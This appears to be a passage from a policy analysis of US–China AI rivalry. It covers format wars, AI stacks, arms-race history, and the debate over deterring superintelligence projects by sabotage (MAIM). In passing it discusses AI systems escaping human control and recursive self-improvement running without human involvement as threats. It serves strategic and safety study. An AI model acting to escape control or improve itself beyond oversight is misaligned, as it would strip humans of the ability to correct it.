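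Apple needed only enough wealthy customers to attract developers, not most of the world's customers. Microsoft's Windows Phone never had enough users to attract developers, and it failed even though Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world. A company that gives software away may gain little control over it, even if the software succeeds. Most phones in China, for example, run versions of Android without Google's app store or search engine.

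The competition between Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS video recorders ended with one winner. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes how Betamax reached homes in 1975, a year before VHS, and took 58 percent of the market up to 1977. VHS overtook it in 1978 and outsold it four to one by 1984. The machines were about equally good and cost about the same to make, but neither could play the other's tapes.

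JVC did more to recruit other manufacturers, including its giant parent company, Matsushita, and together they could supply a market too large for any one firm. Then video rental shops began to stock mostly VHS tapes, which led more buyers to choose VHS and shops to stock even more VHS tapes. Cusumano and colleagues think Beta might have survived as a second format without this feedback. The process may have been less automatic than it looks, because Park (2004) found no point in the simulations in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* beyond which one format's victory was irreversible.

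Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988. JVC had won, but according to a teaching case from NYU Stern, it earned little on its investment because it had shared the technology so openly. Chinese companies that give away their models could have the same problem.

A company can use several AI models, sending easy questions to a cheap Chinese one and hard questions to an expensive American one. Most households wanted only one video recorder and a large choice of tapes, so Betamax's loss to VHS is a poor guide to the future of AI models. AI chips are more like video recorders, because software written for one kind often does not run on another.

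### What other countries buy

The consultancy BCG (2026) expects the American and Chinese AI stacks to become less and less compatible, so companies may soon have to choose a whole stack instead of choosing each part separately. BCG sells advice on such choices, so it has some reason to stress their urgency.

For now, many buyers can choose a model by price. In May 2026 BCG put the price of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, then the best Chinese model, at $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company that processed a trillion tokens a year would save about $9.5 million by switching, if the cheaper model did the job equally well. If switching took 20 engineers six months and cost $2 million, the company would recover the money in under three months. A company with a hundredth of the usage and the same switching cost would need 21 years. The heaviest users therefore switch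 first, and many others may not switch even when a much cheaper model is available.

Changing chips is harder. BCG says most AI code written for Nvidia's CUDA software would need rewriting for CANN, Huawei's equivalent. It also expects developers in each country to tune their models for their own country's chips, which would gradually make the models harder to move to other chips. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, a model optimised to run on Huawei's chips, although it had trained the model at least partly on Nvidia's.

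The American government encourages companies to export chips, models, cloud services and software as a package. A customer that buys the whole package may find it hard to replace one part without replacing the others, and it also becomes more dependent on the American government's decisions. According to BCG, Anthropic released a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards in June 2026. Days later the American government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer. The November licensing rule for chip sales to countries such as Singapore and Brazil could also make American suppliers look unreliable.

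An open-weight model avoids part of this problem, because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has already downloaded. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) note that both governments' AI plans now call for open models, which is a change for the United States. They recommend more American support for such models to counter the influence China hopes to gain from its own.

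China has other advantages in poorer countries. BCG counts it as the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South, about 50 percent more than in 2015. A government that already relies on Chinese loans and builders may find a Chinese AI stack the easiest to adopt. But close trade ties with China don't prevent a country from buying American software.

Some countries are tying themselves closely to the United States. Japan's SoftBank has put over $60 billion into OpenAI, and the United Arab Emirates is building a five-gigawatt AI campus with American partners. India has not committed to one side. It is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also works with Europe, the Emirates and, to a lesser degree, China.

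Countries can also build some of their own AI. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* argues that this gives them more bargaining power even if they still depend on one or both of the big suppliers. Few could replace those suppliers altogether. In early 2026 Mistral, Europe's leading model company, had about 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

### Chinese models in American companies

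Some American companies use Chinese AI models, which makes it harder to keep the two countries' spheres apart. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of these companies. It found that they choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. It also found that no American open-weight model offered comparable performance at the price buyers wanted.

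IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from the investigation. The Qwen models Airbnb uses run on servers in the United States and handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

The chairmen compare this with Huawei's cheap network equipment, which spread among small American carriers until Congress created a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that AI models will be even harder to trace, because anyone can adapt and rename them. They also point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

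The chairmen are right that many companies may not know which models their suppliers use. But replacing a model looks much easier than replacing a telephone network. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. If Beijing cut off access, American companies could keep running their existing copies while they looked for a replacement. China's leverage would come from withholding better models later, and it would be strong only if nobody else sold a good substitute.

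### Kahl's forecast of a divided lead

Colin Kahl, who directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, expects neither country to win outright. In his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he calls the most plausible outcome "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". The United States would keep its lead in the most advanced AI services, while China would gain ground in spreading slightly weaker but cheaper technology worldwide and in putting AI into machines, factories and infrastructure.

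In Kahl's account, the two superpowers lead mainly in different types of technology, whereas in a world of two AI spheres, each would supply its own territory. A bank in Jakarta could buy American AI to detect fraud while a nearby factory installed Chinese robots. If many countries bought from both superpowers, those countries would be in neither one's sphere.

Much of the evidence fits Kahl's description, including the large American lead in compute. According to BCG, China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and its open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025. Downloads are a weak measure of influence, though, since developers may never use a model they download.

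One of Kahl's reasons has held up less well. He thought the decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips made this outcome more likely. Few of those chips seem to have arrived, but Chinese models spread anyway. Either the H200 sales mattered less than he thought, or the effect of not having the chips has yet to appear.

A more serious objection is that both countries are working to remove the asymmetry. China is developing its own advanced chips and frontier models, and the American government wants more open models, which would compete with China's cheap exports. An American lead in models might also spread to the fields where China is ahead if AGI could design better robots and run factories.

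Kahl's forecast therefore describes 2026 better than it describes an equilibrium. A divided lead would last longer if the two countries wanted different things from AI, as Apple and Google did from phones. That is partly true today, but China's focus on cheap applications may result as much from its shortage of chips as from its preferences.

A partial division into US and Chinese AI spheres looks more likely than a complete one. Chips and cloud services could split along political lines because they are expensive to replace and governments can control who buys them, but models are easier to copy and combine. A complete split would probably require both governments to keep punishing countries that bought from the other side, even when their own companies lost sales as a result.

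### Where the comparison with firms fails

A firm that gives up loses only its investment, and its owners can put their money elsewhere, but a government may see falling behind as a threat to its survival. In the earlier example, the leader earned 9, the follower 1 and level firms 3 each. If being far behind is worth −5 to a country instead of 1, the follower would gain 8 by catching up and the leader would lose 6, so the follower has more reason to work hard.

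States also cannot go bankrupt and disappear as firms can. If a Chinese AI company failed, the government could pay another to continue. The House committees say state funds and subsidised compute already help leading Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses. One-sided dominance is therefore less likely than a patent race would suggest, because the country that is behind may keep competing long after a firm would have quit.

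But a state that is losing can attack its rival, an option Sony did not have when JVC's VHS format pulled ahead. A contest that would end in monopoly between firms could therefore end in war between states, so the leading state has to consider whether its success will provoke an attack.

There is also no court or regulator above the two countries. Patent law creates the prize in a patent race by stopping the loser from copying the winner, but nobody can give the United States an enforceable worldwide patent on AGI, so a lead is harder to keep. But while competition authorities can stop a dominant firm from buying its last rival or forcing customers to boycott that rival, no authority could stop a dominant country from doing something similar. Outside enforcement has limits even in the aircraft industry. The United States and the European Union fought over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus at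 the World Trade Organization for 17 years, and suspended their tariffs in 2021 by negotiating a truce.

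## What long rivalries between states suggest

Political scientists have compiled lists of rivalries between states over power and status, and studied how long they lasted, which ones led to war and how the rest ended. This research shows which endings are common and what tends to cause them, but it can't predict what the United States and China will do.

### Which states count as rivals

In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz call a rivalry enduring if the same two states have at least six militarised disputes over at least 20 years. A militarised dispute is one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. Diehl and Goertz found 63 enduring rivalries between 1816 and 1992.

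William Thompson instead identifies rivalries by how governments saw each other. He counts two states as strategic rivals if each regards the other as an enemy, a competitor of about the same rank, and a source of threats that could become military. His 2001 list has 174 such rivalries between 1816 and 1999. This approach suits a contest over AI better, because chip restrictions and secret cyberattacks can make two countries enemies without any show of force. But it depends on historians judging correctly what past leaders believed.

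*Strategic Rivalries*, an article for the US Army War College (Echevarria 2026), classifies the United States and China as rivals under either approach to defining rivalry. It reports that rivals fought 77 percent of all wars between 1816 and 1999, and 91 percent of those after 1945. Many rivals never fight a war, so these figures do not mean that most rivalries lead to one.

Most rival states have quarrelled over territory or rank, and much less often over ideology. The United States and China have a territorial dispute over Taiwan, while their competition over AI is mostly about rank. An agreement on AI would therefore leave Taiwan, the most likely cause of war between them, unresolved.

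### How long rivalries last and how they end

*How Rivalries End* (Ganguly, Rasler and Thompson, 2013) is the main study of the subject. Michael Mazarr, writing for Engelsberg Ideas, cites its findings that great-power rivalries since 1816 lasted about 60 years on average and that only three lasted a century. If the rivalry between the United States and Communist China began in 1949, one of two starting dates Mazarr gives, it is already older than the average. His other date, around 2010, makes it about 16 years old. The later date seems more sensible, because the two governments put much of their hostility aside in 1972 and worked together against the Soviet Union.

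An average of 60 years is a poor guide to when a particular rivalry will end. If the chance of ending is one in 60 every year, the US–China rivalry has a 15 percent chance of ending within ten years and a 33 percent chance by 2050. If AGI arrives in the next decade, the two countries will probably still be rivals.

Echevarria uses the same book to count how 139 rivalries ended, including many between smaller states. In 76 of them, the two sides eased their hostility while both could still compete. In 62, one side lost the ability to compete. Defeat or collapse accounted for 48 of those, and in about 15 one side conceded to avoid a war. (The totals are off by one in two places.)

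Echevarria concludes that the American rivalry with China has almost an even chance of ending with one side unable to compete. He recommends "strategic preclusion", closing off a rival's options before it can use them, and gives the technology race as an example. American chip controls fit that definition.

But most of the states that lost the ability to compete were defeated or collapsed, and nuclear retaliation makes defeating either the United States or China far too dangerous. Excluding the 48 cases of defeat and collapse, about 84 percent of rivalries ended in easing. That figure is somewhat too high as a guide, because a nuclear power can still collapse, as the Soviet Union did when it had thousands of warheads. Still, a rival that expects to collapse has strong reasons to fight first, and Echevarria accepts that a country losing its ability to compete too quickly might go to war.

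Mazarr also cites a RAND study that found seven routes from great-power rivalry to better relations. The examples below are from his essay.

| Route | Example | Is it open to the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest and occupation | The Second World War | No, because of nuclear weapons |
| Defeat without occupation | Germany in the First World War | Only at the risk of nuclear war |
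| Political transformation or revolution | The Soviet Union | Yes, but neither can safely force it on the other |
| Break-up of a state | The Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian empires | Very unlikely |
| Acceptance of a lower rank | The Netherlands | Unlikely, except in particular fields |
| A greater threat elsewhere | Britain and France facing Germany | Yes, if both see the same threat |
| A decision that easing tensions pays | Britain and the rising United States | Yes |

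Mazarr thinks any ending will combine political change, a greater threat and a decision that easing tensions is worthwhile. He includes technological dangers among the possible greater threats, so AI could help to end the rivalry. But Britain and France were able to unite against Germany without giving up their own weapons. If the danger comes from American and Chinese AI programmes, each country has to restrain itself as well as cooperate with the other. The British and French example fits better if the threat is a terrorist group with AI-designed weapons, or an AI system that has escaped all human control.

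### Arms races in numbers and in quality

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington asked when an arms race leads to war and when it substitutes for war. He defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions with conflicting aims or mutual fears. It can end in war, in an agreement, or with one side giving up.

Huntington listed 13 arms races since 1840. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987 and added a table of how each one ended. By that table and Huntington's dates, five ended in war after an average of 5.4 years, three ended in agreements after about 11, and four petered out after 20. The thirteenth, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still under way.

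Huntington thought an arms race was most dangerous at the beginning. The challenged state may attack before it loses its advantage. Or it may do nothing until the challenger has caught up, and then rearm in such a panic that the challenger decides to fight while it is still ahead. If the two states get through this period, each comes to expect the other's yearly increases in arms, and the race settles into what Huntington called a "dynamic equilibrium", which is close to managed rivalry.

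The evidence for this pattern is thin. The five races that ended in war led to only two wars, the First and Second World Wars, and a race that war interrupts will naturally be short. The table also lists the naval race between Britain and Germany as fading out in 1912, although the two countries were at war two years later. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* reports a more worrying result, that disputes between states that are building up their arms are more likely to become wars. Critics had blamed an older version of this finding on a flawed index and sample of disputes, but it held when retested with other measures and samples. States that expect a war also arm for it, though, so the arms may not be the cause.

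Huntington distinguished races in numbers from races in quality. In a race for numbers, such as the French and German competition to enlarge their armies, the richer or more determined state gradually pulls ahead. The cost rises every year, and governments stir up hostility to justify it. Eventually one side may prefer war to more spending. Huntington compared such a race to a marathon, and a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, because each new type of weapon makes the old ones less useful. The leader then loses much of its advantage, and both sides start again.

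Britain lost much of its lead over Germany in this way after it built the battleship *Dreadnought*, which carried only heavy guns. Britain had 63 battleships of the older kind to Germany's 26, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. By 1908 it had authorised 12 of the new kind to Germany's nine, or 1.3 to 1. Huntington therefore expected races in quality to keep rivals roughly equal, which he thought made war less likely. He also noted that scientists in different countries tend to make the same discovery at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States.

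AI has features of both kinds of race. New training methods can erase part of a lead in models, and the measured time gap between American and Chinese models is at most as long as the gap between the American and Soviet hydrogen weapons. But the quantity of chips also matters, and a stock of chips remains useful when new models arrive. Spending on AI data centres has risen very steeply, which also looks more like a race for numbers. By contrast, the British navy's budget fell from £35.5 million to £32.2 million in the five years around the arrival of the *Dreadnought*, because new ships replaced old ones.

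Two of Huntington's reasons for expecting equality are weaker for AI. Weapons took years to go from design to mass production, which gave the follower time to learn about them and respond, but a company can run a new AI model on thousands of existing chips immediately. Unlike battleships, AI models also already do part of the research on their successors.

Huntington's view that equality is safe also has opponents. Bill Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, expects near-equality with an uncooperative China to produce a race to the bottom in how both countries use AI, and wants the United States to seek decisive superiority. His account of the Cold War makes this look difficult, because he writes that the American nuclear advantage was very short-lived and gave way to decades of stalemate. He does not explain why an advantage in AI, which is much easier to copy than a bomb, would last longer.

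### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began to build a large navy in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz at first wanted a fleet smaller than Britain's but strong enough that the losses Britain would suffer in defeating it would leave Britain exposed to France and Russia. The plan failed because the German ships alarmed Britain into forming friendly relations with both countries.

Britain maintained the balance of power by building more ships and finding new partners. Germany's strength in dreadnoughts and battlecruisers peaked at 64 percent of Britain's in 1911. The two governments never signed an agreement during the race. Between 1912 and 1914 Winston Churchill, then head of the British navy, repeatedly proposed a pause in building, but Germany saw no advantage in stopping while Britain was ahead. Tirpitz eventually accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, mainly because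 Germany needed the money for its army.

This equilibrium covered only ships. In 1914 a crisis in the Balkans set off a war between the continental powers, and Britain joined France and Russia. The naval race did not directly cause the war, but it helped determine who fought on which side. A stable balance in AI could similarly exist alongside a war over Taiwan.

Poor information made the naval race between Britain and Germany worse. In 1909 Britain wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly building battleships faster than it had announced, so it ordered four extra dreadnoughts. Britain made this mistake even though battleships take years to build in shipyards that spies can watch. AI development is harder to observe, because neither Washington nor Beijing can watch a model being trained inside the other's laboratories.

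### The United States and the Soviet Union

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries were close to nuclear war. The scare quickly led to modest steps. In 1963 the two countries set up a direct communications link between their capitals and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They did not agree to the first limits on their long-range weapons until May 1972, almost ten years after the crisis.

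The 1972 agreements protected a balance that already existed, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, so neither could hope to escape retaliation. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had begun fitting several warheads to one missile in 1970, and the Soviet Union soon did the same, so the number of warheads grew while the freeze on launchers held. Huntington had predicted in 1958 that limits on the number of weapons would lead rivals to compete on quality instead.

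The missile-defence treaty is a better precedent for mutual restraint in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up most of a technology that might have let one of them win, and the treaty remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed, until the United States withdrew in 2002. But both had a strong reason to sign, because neither had a defence that worked well and each could cheaply overwhelm the other's by building more missiles. A country that thought it was about to build superintelligence would be giving up much more.

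The agreements limited the rivalry, but it ended only after a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, decided in the 1980s that his country could not afford to continue it. The two governments agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

How much American pressure contributed to Soviet reform is still disputed. The former congressman Mike Gallagher and the former White House official Matt Pottinger believe that Communist governments become less aggressive when they are less comfortable, so they want to put similar pressure on Beijing. Mazarr replies that Soviet leaders turned to reform because they had been losing confidence in their economy for decades. He quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok, who found that President Reagan's hostility strengthened the hardliners in Moscow. China's economy is also far stronger and more connected to the world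 than the Soviet economy was, so the same pressure would probably achieve less.

Hardly anyone foresaw the end of the Cold War. Ganguly and his co-authors recall that for most of it, analysts and governments assumed that the division between East and West would stay as it was. The same assumption about the United States and China may prove wrong, but the Soviet case gives no way to predict when.

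### Britain and the rising United States

Britain is the main example of a leading power that gave way to a rising one without a war. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. It then withdrew most of its warships from the Caribbean.

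Britain could not have kept the balance of power in the Americas for long. By the 1890s the United States had the larger economy, and British Canada was almost impossible to defend against it. Germany was a greater danger and much closer. Giving way in the Americas freed British ships for Europe, and British leaders did not expect the United States to use its new power against Britain itself.

The rivalry continued for some time after the settlement. Huntington's list includes a naval race between Britain and the United States that began in 1916, when the United States decided to build a fleet to match Britain's. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain accepted equality with the United States in battleships, and the treaty also limited Japan's. It was part of a wider bargain in which Britain ended its alliance with Japan. Britain and the United States then competed in cruisers, whose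 numbers the treaty did not limit, until another agreement in 1930. The whole process took about 35 years.

Britain accepted American leadership in the Caribbean, giving up positions there that it did not need for its own safety. The United States and China would find it hard to do the same with AI, because a government that thinks AGI will decide every other contest cannot treat any part of the AI competition as minor. But if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology that spreads over decades, accommodation becomes much easier. The United States could accept Chinese leadership in robots or cheap models, and China could accept an American lead in the most expensive models.

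Timing also affects whether rivals agree to limits. Britain could accept naval equality with the United States in 1922 because the Americans were clearly able to build an equal fleet. Germany refused a pause that would have kept it permanently behind, and in 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it expected the plan to preserve the American lead. Huntington observed that the stronger side often proposes a freeze when it is furthest ahead, while the weaker side asks for equality. This history suggests that China will be more willing to accept limits on AI after it catches up, or once it is convinced that being behind is not dangerous.

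### Whether to name an end state

American officials have mostly avoided saying how the rivalry with China should end. Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who proposed aiming for a steady state, called competition "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved". Rush Doshi, a former China official at the White House, argues that the contest cannot end as neatly as the Cold War did. The analysts David Santoro and Brad Glosserman think naming an end state is "pointless and problematic" for now. Nobody can know how China will change, and Chinese leaders may take any talk of a different China as a threat to overthrow them.

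Mazarr objects that endless competition is dangerous in itself. If Chinese leaders believe that nothing they do will end American pressure, they have no reason to moderate their behaviour, and Chinese officials who favour compromise cannot promise their colleagues anything in return for it. Fatalism may also lead either side to take extreme action. Mazarr recalls that American pressure in 1940 and 1941 led Japan to fight a war it could not expect to win rather than give up its ambitions.

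He proposes that the United States describe two periods. For now, it would compete hard, though it could name some issues on which it would welcome more Chinese influence. Later, if China stopped using coercion, stealing technology and trading unfairly, the two countries would still compete but no longer prepare mainly to fight each other. He compares this later period to American relations with Japan in the 1970s and 1980s, when the two were allies and fierce commercial competitors.

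*Forever Competition* (2024), an article in *International Affairs*, agrees that refusing to choose an end state could make the rivalry harder to resolve. But it argues that choosing one might not help, because people pay more attention to threats than to reassurance, a tendency psychologists call negativity bias. The article considers three endings that Americans might welcome, in which China accommodates American interests, becomes a democracy or collapses. It finds that none would be likely to end the competition, because Americans would still find something to fear.

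Mazarr's proposal has a related weakness, because his preferred ending requires a more satisfied and less aggressive China, which he admits does not look imminent under Xi Jinping. An American list of the changes China must make could look to Beijing much like a demand for surrender. Saying what would end a particular measure may be more useful than describing how the whole rivalry should end. For example, Washington could say which safeguards would allow it to relax a chip restriction. Beijing would then have a reason to offer them, and the two governments would not have to agree on what the world should look like in 2060.

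### How far the comparison holds

Findings about past rivalries depend heavily on which cases are included. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* covers 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and only four avoided war. Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, likewise find that the vast majority of such power shifts since 1500 involved war between great powers. These findings sound much worse than those in *How Rivalries End*, but they cover only changes at the top of the international order and include centuries when kings fought over inheritances. Both of the Belfer Center's cases since 1945 ended without war, but two cases are too few to show that nuclear weapons keep the peace, and the other 14 predate these weapons.

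*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The works generally agree that the AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. They also point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced everyone of AI's danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. One of the reviewed works contrasts the Baruch Plan with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

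Companies may matter most for how the competition ends. Huntington thought cost had historically been the strongest motive for limiting arms. In 1902 Argentina and Chile gave up a 12-year arms race because both were running out of money. AI companies, unlike navies, sell what they build, so the competition could pay for itself for decades. Governments would then feel much less pressure to stop. If AI proved unprofitable, investors might slow the race without either government deciding to.

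Close trade ties distinguish the US–China rivalry from the Cold War, but they offer limited protection against war. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and never fought each other directly, whereas Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914. Trade gives companies in both countries a reason to oppose a complete break, but it did not prevent the 1914 war, which began over something else.

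The pace of AI is a more serious problem for the comparison. Talks on the 1972 arms agreements took two and a half years, and in that time the United States began to deploy multiple warheads, which the freeze on launchers did not cover. If the United States and China had negotiated an AI agreement for as long and signed it in December 2026, they would have begun in mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Their first draft would have left out the training method behind much of the progress since. An agreement could avoid some of this problem by limiting something that changes more slowly than models do, such as the amount of compute in a data centre, or by requiring regular meetings to revise its terms.

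## Whether threats of sabotage and supply cut-offs can keep a balance

A government deters a rival by convincing it that an action is not worth taking. One way is to threaten punishment, as nuclear powers do when they promise to answer an attack in kind. Another is denial, making the rival expect to fail, for example by arming a country the rival might invade. The United States and China already deter each other from nuclear attack, and several strategists have asked whether they could also deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI.

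In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that threats of sabotage could keep a balance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, a state finds a rival's bid for superintelligence intolerable because the rival could dictate terms to everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. The threatened state can disable the project, because frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. The rival holds back because it expects others to do this before the project is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and that it needs no treaty, only governments that recognise the situation they are in.

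They doubt that a state could protect its project. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also interfere during construction.

The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from spying, through secret and then open interference with the project, to physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want each government to explain its ladder in advance, so that the other does not mistake a limited act for the start of a war. They also want data centres far from cities, inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. They take the last idea from the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union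 gave up most missile defences.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the victim's ability to hit back after an attack. Tan puts this in a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

[I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize above 102, and one with a 10 percent chance needs a prize above 910. The more terrible the retaliation, the safer both sides are. Tan assumes that nobody can retaliate against a country that has AGI under its control, so nothing similar restrains the country about to get it.

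Under MAIM, rivals have to act before a destabilising AI project succeeds. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed presenting MAIM, urged Washington to make clear that such a project "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) drop that language in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published that September. They say MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers those who judged MAIM by the standards of mutual destruction, but the new comparison is less reassuring because Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do.

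### Seeing the project

A state cannot stop a project it does not know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that the things a foreign government can count most easily, such as chips and data centres, may not show how close a project is to superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. A government could also see a threat where there is none. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake the stockpile for a bid for dominance.

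False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in 20 large Chinese projects is a real bid for dominance, and American agencies recognise 90 percent of the real bids but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of the innocent projects. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct.

The first Soviet nuclear test was much easier to detect than superintelligence would be. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the results. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a comparable way to detect superintelligence is unlikely.

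Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, because that is their job. This is true, but a mistake matters more when a government has announced that it will act on its suspicions.

Inspections would reduce the errors, and supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular. In the paper, David Abecassis writes that a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but is supposed to get them by making the threat. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival let inspectors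 in, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

### Drawing a line

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. This is the most plausible way to gain a sudden and overwhelming lead, and also a plausible way to lose control of the AI systems.

MIRI objects that this line is too close to the disaster. Recursive self-improvement might move too fast for anyone to respond. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a confrontation. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its AI research and development at 26 percent. Humans still supervised the work, so it had not crossed the line, but there is no obvious percentage between 26 and 100 at which another government should act. A company also cannot easily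 avoid the line by working on something else, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

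This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but the power grid is an easy case because everybody would notice if it failed and no country has a legitimate reason to attack it. AI companies, however, automate research every day to save money, and outsiders can hardly tell how far they have gone. A vague threat against such automation could frighten a government that had no plans to dominate anyone, or fail to restrain one that did.

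MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily and would have more time to act. But that would mean giving up advanced AI and many of its benefits, not only its most dangerous use. It would also mostly restrict the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Beijing could hardly threaten every large American data centre now without seeming to threaten the American economy.

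### Whether an attack would achieve enough

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja also replied to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary written that March by three RAND researchers (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The commentary argues that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because the state loses its project whether it gives in or is attacked. It may as well continue and hope that the threat isn't carried out.

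Some arithmetic shows when this objection holds. Suppose that completing the project would be worth 10 more to a government than holding back. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and k what the government would lose in an attack besides a project it could have given up anyway. It should hold back only if

qk > 10(1 − q)

Let k be the government's loss if sabotage succeeds. To deter the government, k must be above 1.1 if sabotage works 90 percent of the time, and above 10 if it works half the time. If k were zero, the government should go ahead unless sabotage was certain to work. In practice k would be more than zero, since the government would at least have wasted its money.

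MAIM's supporters want attacks to spare ordinary AI services, because a limited attack is less likely to start a war. But sparing them lowers k and so weakens the threat. MIRI similarly expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, because developers would notice the interference and recover. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI thinks a rival would have to threaten wider punishment to deter a country that hoped to dominate the world, and that such threats are more dangerous than denial.

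MIRI may be too quick to dismiss delay, though. A three-month lead disappears if sabotage holds up the leader for three months while the follower keeps working. The follower may then take the lead and become the next target. MIRI reports that something like this often happens in tabletop exercises, where players act out a crisis. The American and Chinese teams secretly sabotage each other, and both continue developing AI, but more slowly. This would be a kind of balance, but it would slow the race more than it would change its direction.

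Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a determined state, but think it would still be useful. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. If it fortified its data centres and refused all inspections, its rivals would at least know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja now describe MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence "for some years" until governments can build something more reliable. The original paper also said that the standoff should not last for decades.

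### Whether retaliation would stay limited

In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the RAND criticism and offers his own alternative. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A threat to do so would not be believable, while a smaller threat would achieve too little. He also fears that constant scrutiny and doubtful evidence would create what the three RAND researchers called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

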